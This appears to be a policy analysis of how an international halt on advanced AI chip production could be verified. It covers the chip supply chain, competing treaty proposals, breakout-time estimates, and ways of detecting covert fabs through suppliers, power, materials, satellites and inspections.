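# Monitoring to Prevent the Covert Resumption of Advanced Chip Production: Scope, Proportionality and the Line Against Mass Surveillance

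## Proposals to halt advanced chip production, and how the chips are made

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialised for training or running artificial intelligence models. Developers train the largest models on a hundred thousand or more of these chips at once, and only a handful of factories can make the chips. Some researchers and campaigners who regard further AI development as dangerous want governments to use that bottleneck to stop or restrict production by international agreement. A production halt is an agreed stop of this kind, whether it covers all advanced AI chips or only some types.

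No halt to advanced chip production exists. If states agreed on one, each would want assurance against covert resumption, in which another party secretly makes prohibited chips or rebuilds the capacity to make them. What inspectors would have to look for depends on how manufacturers make the chips and how much production the agreement stops.

### From design to finished chip

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first design the chip by arranging its transistors (80 billion in an H100), then turn the layout into a set of patterns, one for each layer. Nvidia has no chip factory. It designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty from November 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that argues for an international halt to work on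 superintelligence.

The factory, or fab, starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, names Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany as suppliers. The fab coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects one of the patterns onto it, etches away or adds material along the pattern, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers over several months. One wafer yields a few dozen processors the size of the H100.

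The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV lithography machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. ASML buys these mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Three Berkeley professors, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, note in a 2026 column for Mint that transporting one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. PauseAI puts the price of a machine at 200 million dollars.

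*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which include AI processors. In *Systematically dismantle the compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger estimates that Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and that China's SMIC is further back.

A processor alone is of little use for AI, because it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Modern AI processors use roughly 90 percent of their energy to move data, according to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article on chip design. Manufacturers ease the problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin memory chips wired together vertically and placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM.

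Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts both on a shared base with very dense wiring. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Server makers fit the finished parts to boards, and data-centre operators connect thousands of them.

Cutting off these bottlenecks would affect chip production on different timescales. An EUV machine already in a fab keeps printing chips as long as someone can maintain it, so ending new deliveries would cap capacity without reducing current output. Ending the supply of HBM or CoWoS packaging would halt production of today's kinds of AI chips as soon as stocks ran out.

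No single country has the whole supply chain either. China has probably come closest, because the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of the foreign supply. Fithian, in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still has to buy other components abroad.

### Why act on production

Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty, published in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would restrict both. It relies mainly on hardware restrictions because chips have to be made, shipped and powered, while anyone can copy code at almost no cost.

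Much of the appeal of halting chip production comes from the number of chips needed to train frontier models. Proposals count hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, which MIRI puts at 3 to 10 times that of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full capacity for a week, or about 600,000 seconds, perform about 10²² operations. They would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴, which is slightly below what some near-frontier models took in 2025. Current frontier models take far more. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. The same training would have taken sixteen chips of that type over two thousand years.

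Supporters disagree about how easy it is to hide a data centre. Itay Knaan Harpaz argues in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), a forum post written with help from language models, that data centres are easy to hide and fabs are hard to hide. Krueger thinks data centres are conspicuous too, because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Anyone who doubts that inspectors can find data centres, or tell what the chips inside them are doing, has a strong reason to favour controls on fabs.

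Another argument for halting production is that a pause on frontier AI research becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, advocates a temporary US–China pause called "Plan A", Semafor reported. Each side would declare its computing hardware, and inspectors would count the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that total computing power would keep growing under such an arrangement even if everyone complied, so a state that cheated later would have more chips and could cover the same capability gap in less time. In the paper's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8, whereas Plan A's pause would last five years. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. A production halt would remove the hardware growth that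 drives this result, but a pause might still fail for other reasons.

A production halt also leaves the chips already in data centres untouched. In response to the suggestion that new chips will soon vastly outnumber existing ones, Scher and colleagues point out that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A halt would not stop algorithms from improving either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. The ten-year figure is a poor forecast, because research on algorithms uses many chips and a halt would presumably slow it. Still, better algorithms would make a production halt alone less effective over time, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research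 as well as hardware.

### From tracking to dismantling

The least restrictive proposals let fabs keep making advanced chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that prohibits training runs above a certain size, moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and tracks chip production closely enough to ensure that new chips go only to those centres. Some designs add controls inside the chip, such as a cap on operations or a licence without which it stops working. Such a regime allows chip production but prohibits diverting chips from declared facilities, the sites that states have reported to the inspecting body. Inspectors, much like auditors, check that the number of chips leaving the fabs matches the number arriving at those facilities.

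MIRI's draft treaty begins the same way and adds a penalty. Facilities that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or shut down. Sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment would need approval from the treaty's technical body. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a similar rule, under which authorities halt production at any fab they cannot track, and reserves a general halt for the worst case.

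The draft allows existing chips to stay in use. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It would update its register of them at least every 90 days. Smaller sets could stay where they are as long as nobody networks them into larger ones. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². It also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and ways of fabricating them, so a compliant fab could presumably keep making today's designs while its engineers stopped work on better ones. Inspectors would have to track chip production at the fabs they knew of and make sure they knew of every fab able to make AI chips.

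Scher and colleagues concede that under this permissive approach, breakout time, the interval between a decision to break the agreement and possession of the prohibited capability, might be short because the chips and fabs would still exist. They write that if states decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose the milder course because it preserves the use of existing AI models and seems politically easier, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would compensate for the shorter breakout time. The decade is a rough estimate, but the case for a harsher agreement depends heavily on it, because a longer breakout time is the main benefit such an agreement would bring.

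The "hardwired pause" goes further. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper under that name, and the Berkeley column cited above summarises it. States would stop making training-capable chips, the kind Nvidia sells to large data centres, for perhaps ten years. Fabs could still make inference-only chips, which run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones. States would phase out the old chips as the inference-only ones arrived.

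The distinction rests on a difference in workload. A chip running a model passes data through a fixed set of numerical weights. Training also requires the chip to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, adjust the weights, and repeat this an enormous number of times in step with thousands of other chips. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, and that designers could also make it run only approved models.

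At least one chip of roughly this kind exists. *Hardwired* describes the HC1, sold by the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently etched into the silicon. TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process. Taalas claims a speed of about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, which independent testers had not confirmed when the article appeared. The HC1 shows that the idea works for a small model. It is weaker evidence for large models, because Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights and fills a die of 815 square millimetres. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 dies. The model is not completely frozen, since a small area of ordinary memory on the chip accepts adapters, which are add-on weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

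TSMC makes both the HC1 and Nvidia's processors, so inspectors could not tell them apart by counting the wafers that leave a fab. They would have to examine designs, check the patterns that the fab prints, or test samples of the finished chips. The HC1 uses neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so if every permitted chip were like it, a delivery of HBM to a packaging line would be suspicious in itself. But the proposal covers inference-only chips in general, and a design that loads its weights from memory might well need HBM, in which case such a delivery would no longer be suspicious in itself.

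The Mint column acknowledges that states would have to monitor chip fabrication strictly and take a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that hiding a violation could become easier as training algorithms improve. Its authors also suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Each preserve could lawfully hold prohibited chips, so inspectors would have to account for what went in and out.

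Another worry is that the hardwired pause lets the capacity to run AI models keep growing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference, and notes that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, governance would need to concentrate on inference. In that case, a growing supply of inference-only chips would add to the danger unless the chips reliably ran only approved models. The plan therefore works best if states adopt it before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

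A complete halt would, in principle, remove the need to sort permitted chips from prohibited ones. Knaan Harpaz calls for a full stop to the production and sale of new AI accelerators (AI chips) "destined for datacenter training clusters", with existing hardware left in service. He wants to stop the hardware because he does not believe that anyone can verify limits on software or computing use. He puts the cost in the trillions of dollars and accepts that weather modelling, medical imaging and scientific computing would suffer. However, inspectors cannot tell from a wafer where a chip will be used, so they could enforce his rule only if it covered every data-centre accelerator, whatever the buyer intended.

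Krueger would eliminate both advanced AI chips and the fabs that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and pay a premium to people who handed in unregistered chips. They might also need to monitor people who had worked in the industry, though in his view without "anything approaching mass surveillance". He suggests in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that ending advanced AI chip production is the most robust way to stop the race to superintelligence.

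A reader of Krueger's essay asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, given that he expects people to go on buying phones and laptops. The essay leaves this open. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little if AI hardware went back a decade, and *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also predicts minimal impact on consumer hardware. Even if both are right about consumers, TSMC would keep its EUV machines and engineers if it went on making phone processors, and inspectors would again have to tell one kind of chip from another inside a working fab. Closing all advanced fabs is the only option that makes any output a violation. Monitoring would then shift from the fabs that states had declared to the places where someone might build a new one, and to the machines, materials and people a new one would need.

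### The political position in late 2026

The public debate has moved quickly, but it is mostly about the pace of AI development and seldom about fabs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide effort to slow down. He suggested independent monitors, safety standards among democracies and some means of securing Chinese compliance (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). None of these would close a production line, but Nvidia's shares still fell 3 percent and Intel's 6 percent. President Trump dismissed the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have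 a bill that would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes that bill and any treaty on the nuclear model because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. That objection is more about whether states would keep their word than about whether inspectors could detect a fab. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to open a dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus noted in its introduction to the interview with Fithian and Holliday, and they have not agreed to halt chip production, even partially.

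## What covert resumption would require

Covert resumption includes rebuilding the capacity to make prohibited chips, as well as making them. A state that secretly assembles a set of chipmaking machines has therefore broken the agreement, even if it has not yet made any chips.

Open withdrawal is a different problem from covert resumption. If a state announces its departure and restarts its fabs in plain view, the other parties only have to decide how to respond. The two can overlap, though. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip supply chain as a member and then leave, so their draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips.

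Smuggling and hidden data centres involve chips that already exist, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats both separately from secret production. A smuggler does not need a fab and might take chips from a data centre, divert them in transit, or falsely claim that a recycling plant has melted them. A secret fab is useful only if its chips can be installed somewhere, so a violator who makes new chips has to conceal both a fab and a data centre.

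### The size of the job

The amount of work depends on how many chips the violator wants. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses 100,000 chips as its benchmark for a cutting-edge training run, and the H100 is a convenient unit for the count. The H100's processor die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits, measures about 814 square millimetres, and fabs print it on wafers 300 millimetres across.

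A common approximation for the number of whole dies N on a wafer of diameter d, where each die has area A, is:

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 87. The second term subtracts about 23 incomplete dies around the edge, leaving 63 or 64. Fabs also lose some space to the rim and to test structures, so 60 is a reasonable round figure.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is the least certain input because manufacturers rarely publish it. At 70 percent, a wafer gives 42 good dies, so 100,000 chips take about 2,400 wafers. They take about 2,100 wafers at 80 percent and 3,000 at 55 percent. A yield of 70 percent is plausible for a mature process, partly because Nvidia disables part of every H100 it sells, so a die with a few faults can still be usable.

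The largest fabs process around 100,000 wafers a month. An order of 2,400 wafers is about 17 hours of such a fab's output and fits in 96 of the 25-wafer carriers that fabs use to move wafers. The order would still take months to complete, since each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, but it would use very little of the fab's capacity.

Producing 2,400 wafers would not occupy many lithography machines either. A process of the H100's generation uses EUV light for roughly 14 layers, so the wafers would need about 34,000 exposures. A commercial EUV machine can make up to about 160 an hour, and at that rate one machine would finish in nine days of uninterrupted running. A crude machine that made ten an hour would take 140 days.

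Making the memory would take about four times as many wafers as making the processors, and a different kind of fab. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in five stacks of eight dies each, so 100,000 processors need half a million stacks, or four million memory dies. About 580 dies of roughly 110 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so at 70 percent yield the memory takes around 10,000 wafers. The silicon base that joins each processor to its memory adds about 3,300 more, because each base covers at least 1,500 square millimetres and only about 30 fit on a wafer. Those wafers are simpler to make, but the assembly is difficult and few firms can do it.

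A violator who planned ahead could stockpile memory before the halt and avoid having to make it. Half a million bare stacks, each about a square centimetre in area and less than a millimetre thick, have a combined volume of under 50 litres and could be kept in a cupboard. Finding a supplier willing to sell that many off the books would be much harder than storing them.

These figures shrink in proportion to the target. One good wafer holds enough processors for two clusters above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. At any of these scales, covert production is difficult because the violator needs a working process, not because of the volume. Whether the violator has one depends on how much of the chip industry the agreement has left in place.

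### Making prohibited chips at a declared fab

If some advanced production continues legally, the easiest way to cheat is to make more chips than the fab reports. The fab's managers would need wafers and chemicals that do not appear in the accounts, false production records, and a way to get the extra chips out of the building. They would also need a packaging plant and a memory supplier willing to cooperate.

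They might not need extra wafers. If the true yield is 70 percent and the fab reports 60, six good chips per wafer are recorded as scrap. At that rate, 100,000 chips accumulate after about 17,000 wafers, less than a week's output for one of the largest fabs. The draft treaty treats defective chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, but that rule is in its article on data centres. To close this gap, it would also have to cover rejected dies at the fab.

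A firm could in principle under-report its output on its own to supply a black market. It would have to trust many employees to keep quiet, and it would risk its whole legal business to sell a small part of its output. A government that controlled or protected the firm could offer it secrecy and immunity, which makes a state-backed scheme more likely. Under a complete halt, there would be no legal output to under-report.

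Baker also considers undeclared machines at a declared fab, perhaps in a room that does not appear on the plans. The site already has clean rooms, ultrapure water, a large power supply and trained staff, and one more delivery of chemicals attracts little notice. The machines are harder to obtain. An EUV machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, and a production line also needs tools to deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. A firm would have to get all of these from suppliers who were also being monitored. It might manage this with a government's help, but if the fab already has permitted machines, using those is easier.

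Switching a permitted line to a prohibited design is attractive because the machines, materials and staff can stay the same. A fab prints the patterns on its masks, the plates used for each layer of a chip, so one that makes phone processors on a suitable process could make AI processors by loading a different set. The violator needs a finished design, which a chip company already owns and a state could steal, plus the masks, memory and packaging. It also needs engineers to adjust the process for a much larger chip, because a defect that ruins one of several hundred phone chips on a wafer ruins a much larger share of a wafer of H100s.

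Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large memory capacity and specialised multiplication circuits, but they concede that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. A violator would presumably exploit this, for instance by describing an AI processor as a graphics or networking chip. A list of authorised designs, as in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, and sampling partway through production, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests, would both help. But where advanced fabs stay open, switching designs is still probably the fastest way to resume, and a firm with its own fab and designers has most of what it needs to do this.

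### Building an undeclared fab

After the declared fabs close, a violator has to set up somewhere else, and the obvious source of equipment is the closed fabs. Under the draft treaty, the monitoring requirement ends when a fab has shut down or changed its use under satisfactory oversight, but the machines survive unless somebody destroys them. Baker lists diverting chipmaking machines from the facilities meant to eliminate them as one way to cheat, and a false certificate of destruction would be very useful to a state planning to resume production.

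Used chipmaking equipment is already traded. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* cites a Reuters investigation which found that Chinese engineers had bought older ASML components on the secondary market and salvaged parts from used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at online auctions in China. Export controls have not stopped such efforts, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes a state-backed network of fabs around Huawei that circumvents the controls.

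A secret fab would have to keep its machines running without the manufacturer's help. A bill before the US Congress would bar ASML from servicing immersion machines already installed at certain Chinese chipmakers, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian news report, and its sponsors evidently expect this to hurt those chipmakers. A secret fab would be worse off than they are, because it could not openly order spare parts or ask the manufacturer for advice. Its operators would need a store of spares, people who had maintained the machines before, and their own supply of wafers, gases and light-sensitive film. All of that points to a state that had an advanced chip industry before the halt, or that could recruit from one.

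A violator with no access to existing machines has to build them. China is the only country known to be attempting this on a large scale, and its progress has been uneven. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports strong sales for Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, but compares an output of five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. Those five are immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and print coarser patterns than EUV machines. Most of their parts come from China, but bin.ua reports that some critical components still come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers are holding back production this year.

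No small group could do any of this. Even with a stolen design and a few sympathetic engineers, it would have nowhere to make the chips. It might smuggle finished chips, or its members might sell parts and know-how to a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex. The latter predicts that this barrier will hold for some years but weaken if dangerous training comes to need fewer or simpler chips.

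### Breakout time

For a violator starting from nothing, breakout time covers obtaining machines, getting a fab to work, making and installing the chips, and training a model. The protection this gives depends on when the other parties find out. If the effort takes ten years and they find out after three, they have seven years to apply pressure, but if it takes nine months and they find out after six, they have three months.

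The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose keeps both chips and fabs, so a state could expel the inspectors and begin training on its existing hardware. That might take several months and would require no chip production. Destroying the chips but keeping the fabs would add the time needed to make, package and install new chips, for a total of perhaps a year. Closing the fabs but keeping the chips would not lengthen breakout time at first, because the violator would use the old chips. A violator would face the decade or more of rebuilding that Scher and colleagues suggest only if both the chips and the fabs were gone.

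Their draft instead allows a cap on annual production, set high enough to replace ageing chips but too low for anyone to build up spare capacity. A cap limits how many chips a state has when it leaves the agreement, but does not lengthen the time it needs to use them.

### Is a decade realistic?

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also says that replicating the supply chain would probably take more than ten years, even for a technologically advanced country. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, says it would be incredibly difficult and costly for any country, including the United States, to move the whole chain within its borders. These are expert judgements, best checked against how long real programmes have taken.

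China's EUV programme is the closest comparison. Jacobs describes a six-year national initiative whose engineers, several of them formerly at ASML, completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not produced a working chip at the time of the report. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If the initiative began around 2019, the first working chips would take nine to eleven years, and mass production longer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that China was publicising a breakthrough in October 2026, though the headline indicates that it was still far behind ASML.

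ASML took longer, building its first EUV prototype in 2001 and seeing chips made with the technology reach the mass market in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses this history as a base rate in two ways. One starts from the date when China began and adds the time the global industry needed to bring a technology to commercial maturity. The other matches China's current machine to one in ASML's sequence and counts forward from there. A crude version of the second method adds ASML's eighteen years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype, which gives 2043. That is probably too late, because China's engineers know that the approach works and have ASML's parts to copy.

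Progress on the older immersion technology has also been slow. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, was founded in 2002. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that a state-owned firm is now producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The firm had absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and other companies. According to the report, the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. The AI Futures Project had estimated in June, according to bin.ua, that commercial use of Chinese immersion machines would not begin until the mid-2030s.

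Firms that can buy their equipment move much faster. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took the world's most experienced manufacturer four and a half years, working openly and with willing suppliers. So a large part of the decade must go to replacing the machine makers and their suppliers. A state that had hidden a full set of machines would skip that part. It might need about four or five years, as TSMC did, or less if it could reuse a suitable building, although secrecy would slow everything down.

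Another reason a decade may be too long is that commercial programmes aim for machines that run day and night at a competitive cost, while a covert programme needs perhaps 34,000 good exposures and can tolerate waste. A machine too slow for any customer to buy could still print 100,000 processors in under half a year. But it would have to place each layer as accurately as a commercial machine, and home-built optics have struggled to achieve that accuracy. According to Jacobs, the Chinese institute that supplies the optics for the Shenzhen prototype was still well behind Zeiss in accuracy.

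A violator could avoid EUV altogether by using immersion machines. These print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure, and a fab can make 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing the same layer several times. China's SMIC has already made chips of that class this way on ASML's machines. Repeated exposure makes the layers harder to align and lowers the yield, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). If only 30 percent of the dies worked and each had half the performance of an H100, a wafer would give 9 H100-equivalents instead of 42, and the violator would need about 11,000 wafers. That is still only about a ninth of a month's output at one of the largest fabs.

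If states scrapped every EUV machine but went on using immersion machines for ordinary chips, a country with SMIC's experience could resume advanced production in perhaps a year or two. To get a full decade's delay, they would have to scrap or closely watch the immersion machines as well. Scher and colleagues set their definition of an advanced chip at 28 nanometres, which covers this equipment, but ASML alone plans to ship about 130 immersion machines this year, and these machines make a broad range of everyday chips. A decade looks about right for a country that has lost both kinds of machine and the firms that build them, but it is too long for one that has kept either.

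### If the existing chips are already enough

These requirements may matter little if existing chips are enough to build dangerous AI. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 200 times the number in the worked example. Epoch could match 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A violator who obtained just over 2 percent of those 4.5 million would have 100,000 chips and no reason to build a fab. On this view, a production halt would delay dangerous AI only for a limited time, since developers could keep using the chips they have while improving their algorithms.

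Defenders of a halt can reply that it would at least stop the stock of chips from growing, and that the effect would be immediate. Data centres were short of electricity in 2024 and 2025, but the Washington think-tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip supply is now becoming the tightest constraint on AI companies, because they want to expand faster than manufacturers can deliver. Few spare chips are waiting for power, so AI companies would soon have to stop expanding if production halted.

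The existing stock would also wear out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip usually lasts only a few years. If a fifth of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner went out of use each year, about 1.5 million would remain after five years and under 500,000 after ten. The real decline would probably be slower. Owners now discard chips largely because better ones come out, and after a halt they would have good reason to keep old chips running and take parts from dead boards.

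Even on the faster schedule, enough untraced chips would survive the first ten years for several runs of 100,000 chips each. A production halt that did not also cover these chips would therefore give little protection during the years of delay it was meant to provide. If inspectors brought most of them under control, a violator would have to make new chips, and the time needed to rebuild a fab would then matter.

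## Monitoring fabs, machines and materials

The website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that "fairly minimal monitoring of a small number of key suppliers" would prevent secret supply chains during a halt, because chip production is so complex and its steps so interdependent. Inspectors who tracked sales by ASML and the few other critical suppliers should therefore notice any buyer without a declared fab. The website describes its proposals as first-draft ideas that should not be treated as authoritative.

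MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, goes further. Inspectors would monitor the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, the testing, packaging and assembly that follow, and key inputs to production. The treaty leaves the methods to a future annex. Monitoring a few suppliers could replace much of this only if a secret fab had to buy from them and its purchases stood out from those of legal fabs.

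### What gives a fab away

Large fabs use a lot of electricity. TSMC consumed about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023 and shipped about 12 million wafers, or roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At that rate, a fab processing 100,000 wafers a month draws around 270 megawatts. The 2,400 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-class processors would take under 5 gigawatt-hours, or about half a megawatt averaged over a year.

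One EUV machine needs about a megawatt, and a covert line would also have fans, pumps and chillers running all the time. A reasonable guess is 5 to 10 megawatts for a cleanroom of 5,000 square metres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a data centre of that size would be much easier to spot on the grid than the fab that supplied it.

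Water use is an even weaker sign of a fab at this scale. Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers in ultrapure water, which contains almost no dissolved material, and use around 8 cubic metres of water per wafer in total. The largest fabs use about 27 million litres a day. A line making 2,400 wafers a year would use about 53,000 litres a day, roughly what 400 people use at home. The purification equipment is more distinctive than the volume of water, although drug makers and power stations buy similar systems.

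Some chemicals and gases are much better evidence of advanced chip production than others. Every fab needs nitrogen in bulk, and the largest have their own plants to extract it from air. Fabs also use silane, tungsten hexafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride, but so do makers of solar panels or flat screens. EUV photoresist, a light-sensitive film, has few other uses and comes from a handful of mostly Japanese firms. The 34,000 exposures in the example would take only a small amount, under 70 litres at two millilitres a coat. But photoresist usually keeps for only six to twelve months, so a violator could not buy ten years' supply before the halt. It would have to place new orders or learn to make its own.

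A purpose-built fab for advanced chips is distinctive. Its cleanroom needs a heavy floor that damps vibration, a level of pumps underneath, and filters and fans overhead. The site also needs chillers, gas tanks, exhaust stacks and a substation outside. None of this has to be very large. The Belgian research centre imec runs one of the world's most advanced pilot lines in about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom, less than two football pitches. A violator could fit a cleanroom that size inside an ordinary warehouse, or convert an old chip factory that already had most of the outdoor equipment.

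Lithography machines are much harder to disguise. A fab needs at least one, however few chips it makes, and an EUV machine is far too large to deliver discreetly. It also needs constant maintenance, because its light source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the debris gradually fouls a mirror that technicians then have to replace.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), estimated that a strict American cut-off of equipment and service would cripple, and perhaps stop, China's existing advanced fabs within six months. The report argues for tighter controls, and six months may be too short for an operator with a large stock of spare parts.

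A violator can reduce its use of power, water and gas by making fewer chips, but it still needs the machines and their upkeep. That supports MIRI's emphasis on suppliers. The figures usually quoted for fabs, such as hundreds of megawatts and millions of litres of water a day, are therefore a poor guide to what a covert one would use.

### Satellites and power records

Satellite images are attractive because they don't require inspectors to enter a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates using them to detect new fabs as highly feasible within a year, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also lists chip factories among the facilities that remote sensing could find. Neither paper reports a trial of these methods on fabs.

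The closest evidence comes from data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The paper concludes that inspectors could detect most data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody was trying to hide them.

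That threshold does not apply to fabs, because it depends on cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building as small as 2,000 square metres. A fab also has exhaust stacks and gas tanks, which might make it easier to recognise, but a violator could build it among other factories where this equipment is normal. Satellite images also cannot show which chips a fab makes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if the violator builds underground, geophysical sensors may detect the digging without revealing its purpose.

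Power records have a similar weakness. A fab's load is high and hardly changes between day and night, but the same is true of data centres, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many chemical plants. A search for steady loads of 5 to 10 megawatts would produce a long list of candidates, which inspectors could narrow using building permits and tax records. They would need industrial customers' accounts, not those of households. An operator could stay off the list by generating its own power, or by setting up inside a factory that already used a lot of power.

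The best place to hide advanced chip production is probably a legal factory that makes older chips or flat screens, where a cleanroom and deliveries of the right gases look normal. Many such factories would stay open even if every advanced fab closed, so inspectors would have to go inside some of them.

### Inside a declared fab

Regular inspections of the fabs that make AI chips today would not be a large undertaking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 facilities making cutting-edge AI chips and rates inspection and continuous monitoring there as highly feasible within a year. Weekly visits to 20 sites would come to about 1,000 inspections a year. Baker puts the annual total for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, at 2,900.

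It is less certain what inspectors could learn on such visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using the floor area or the number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on production. An EUV machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour could make 1.4 million exposures a year if it ran without interruption, enough for 100,000 wafers at 14 exposures each. The 2,400 wafers in the example are 2.4 percent of that. Counting machines would therefore show that a fab was not making millions of undeclared chips, but could not rule out 100,000 of them.

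Baker proposes instruments on the machines themselves, or on their power supply, to record how much they produce. A tamper-proof counter on each lithography machine could in principle pick up an extra 34,000 exposures. The fab might attribute them to test wafers or repeated steps, so inspectors would have to compare the count with wafer deliveries and scrap. A counter would also miss good chips that the fab had recorded as defective, since their exposures would already be in the accounts. Fabs would also resist handing over machine logs, which contain valuable details of their processes.

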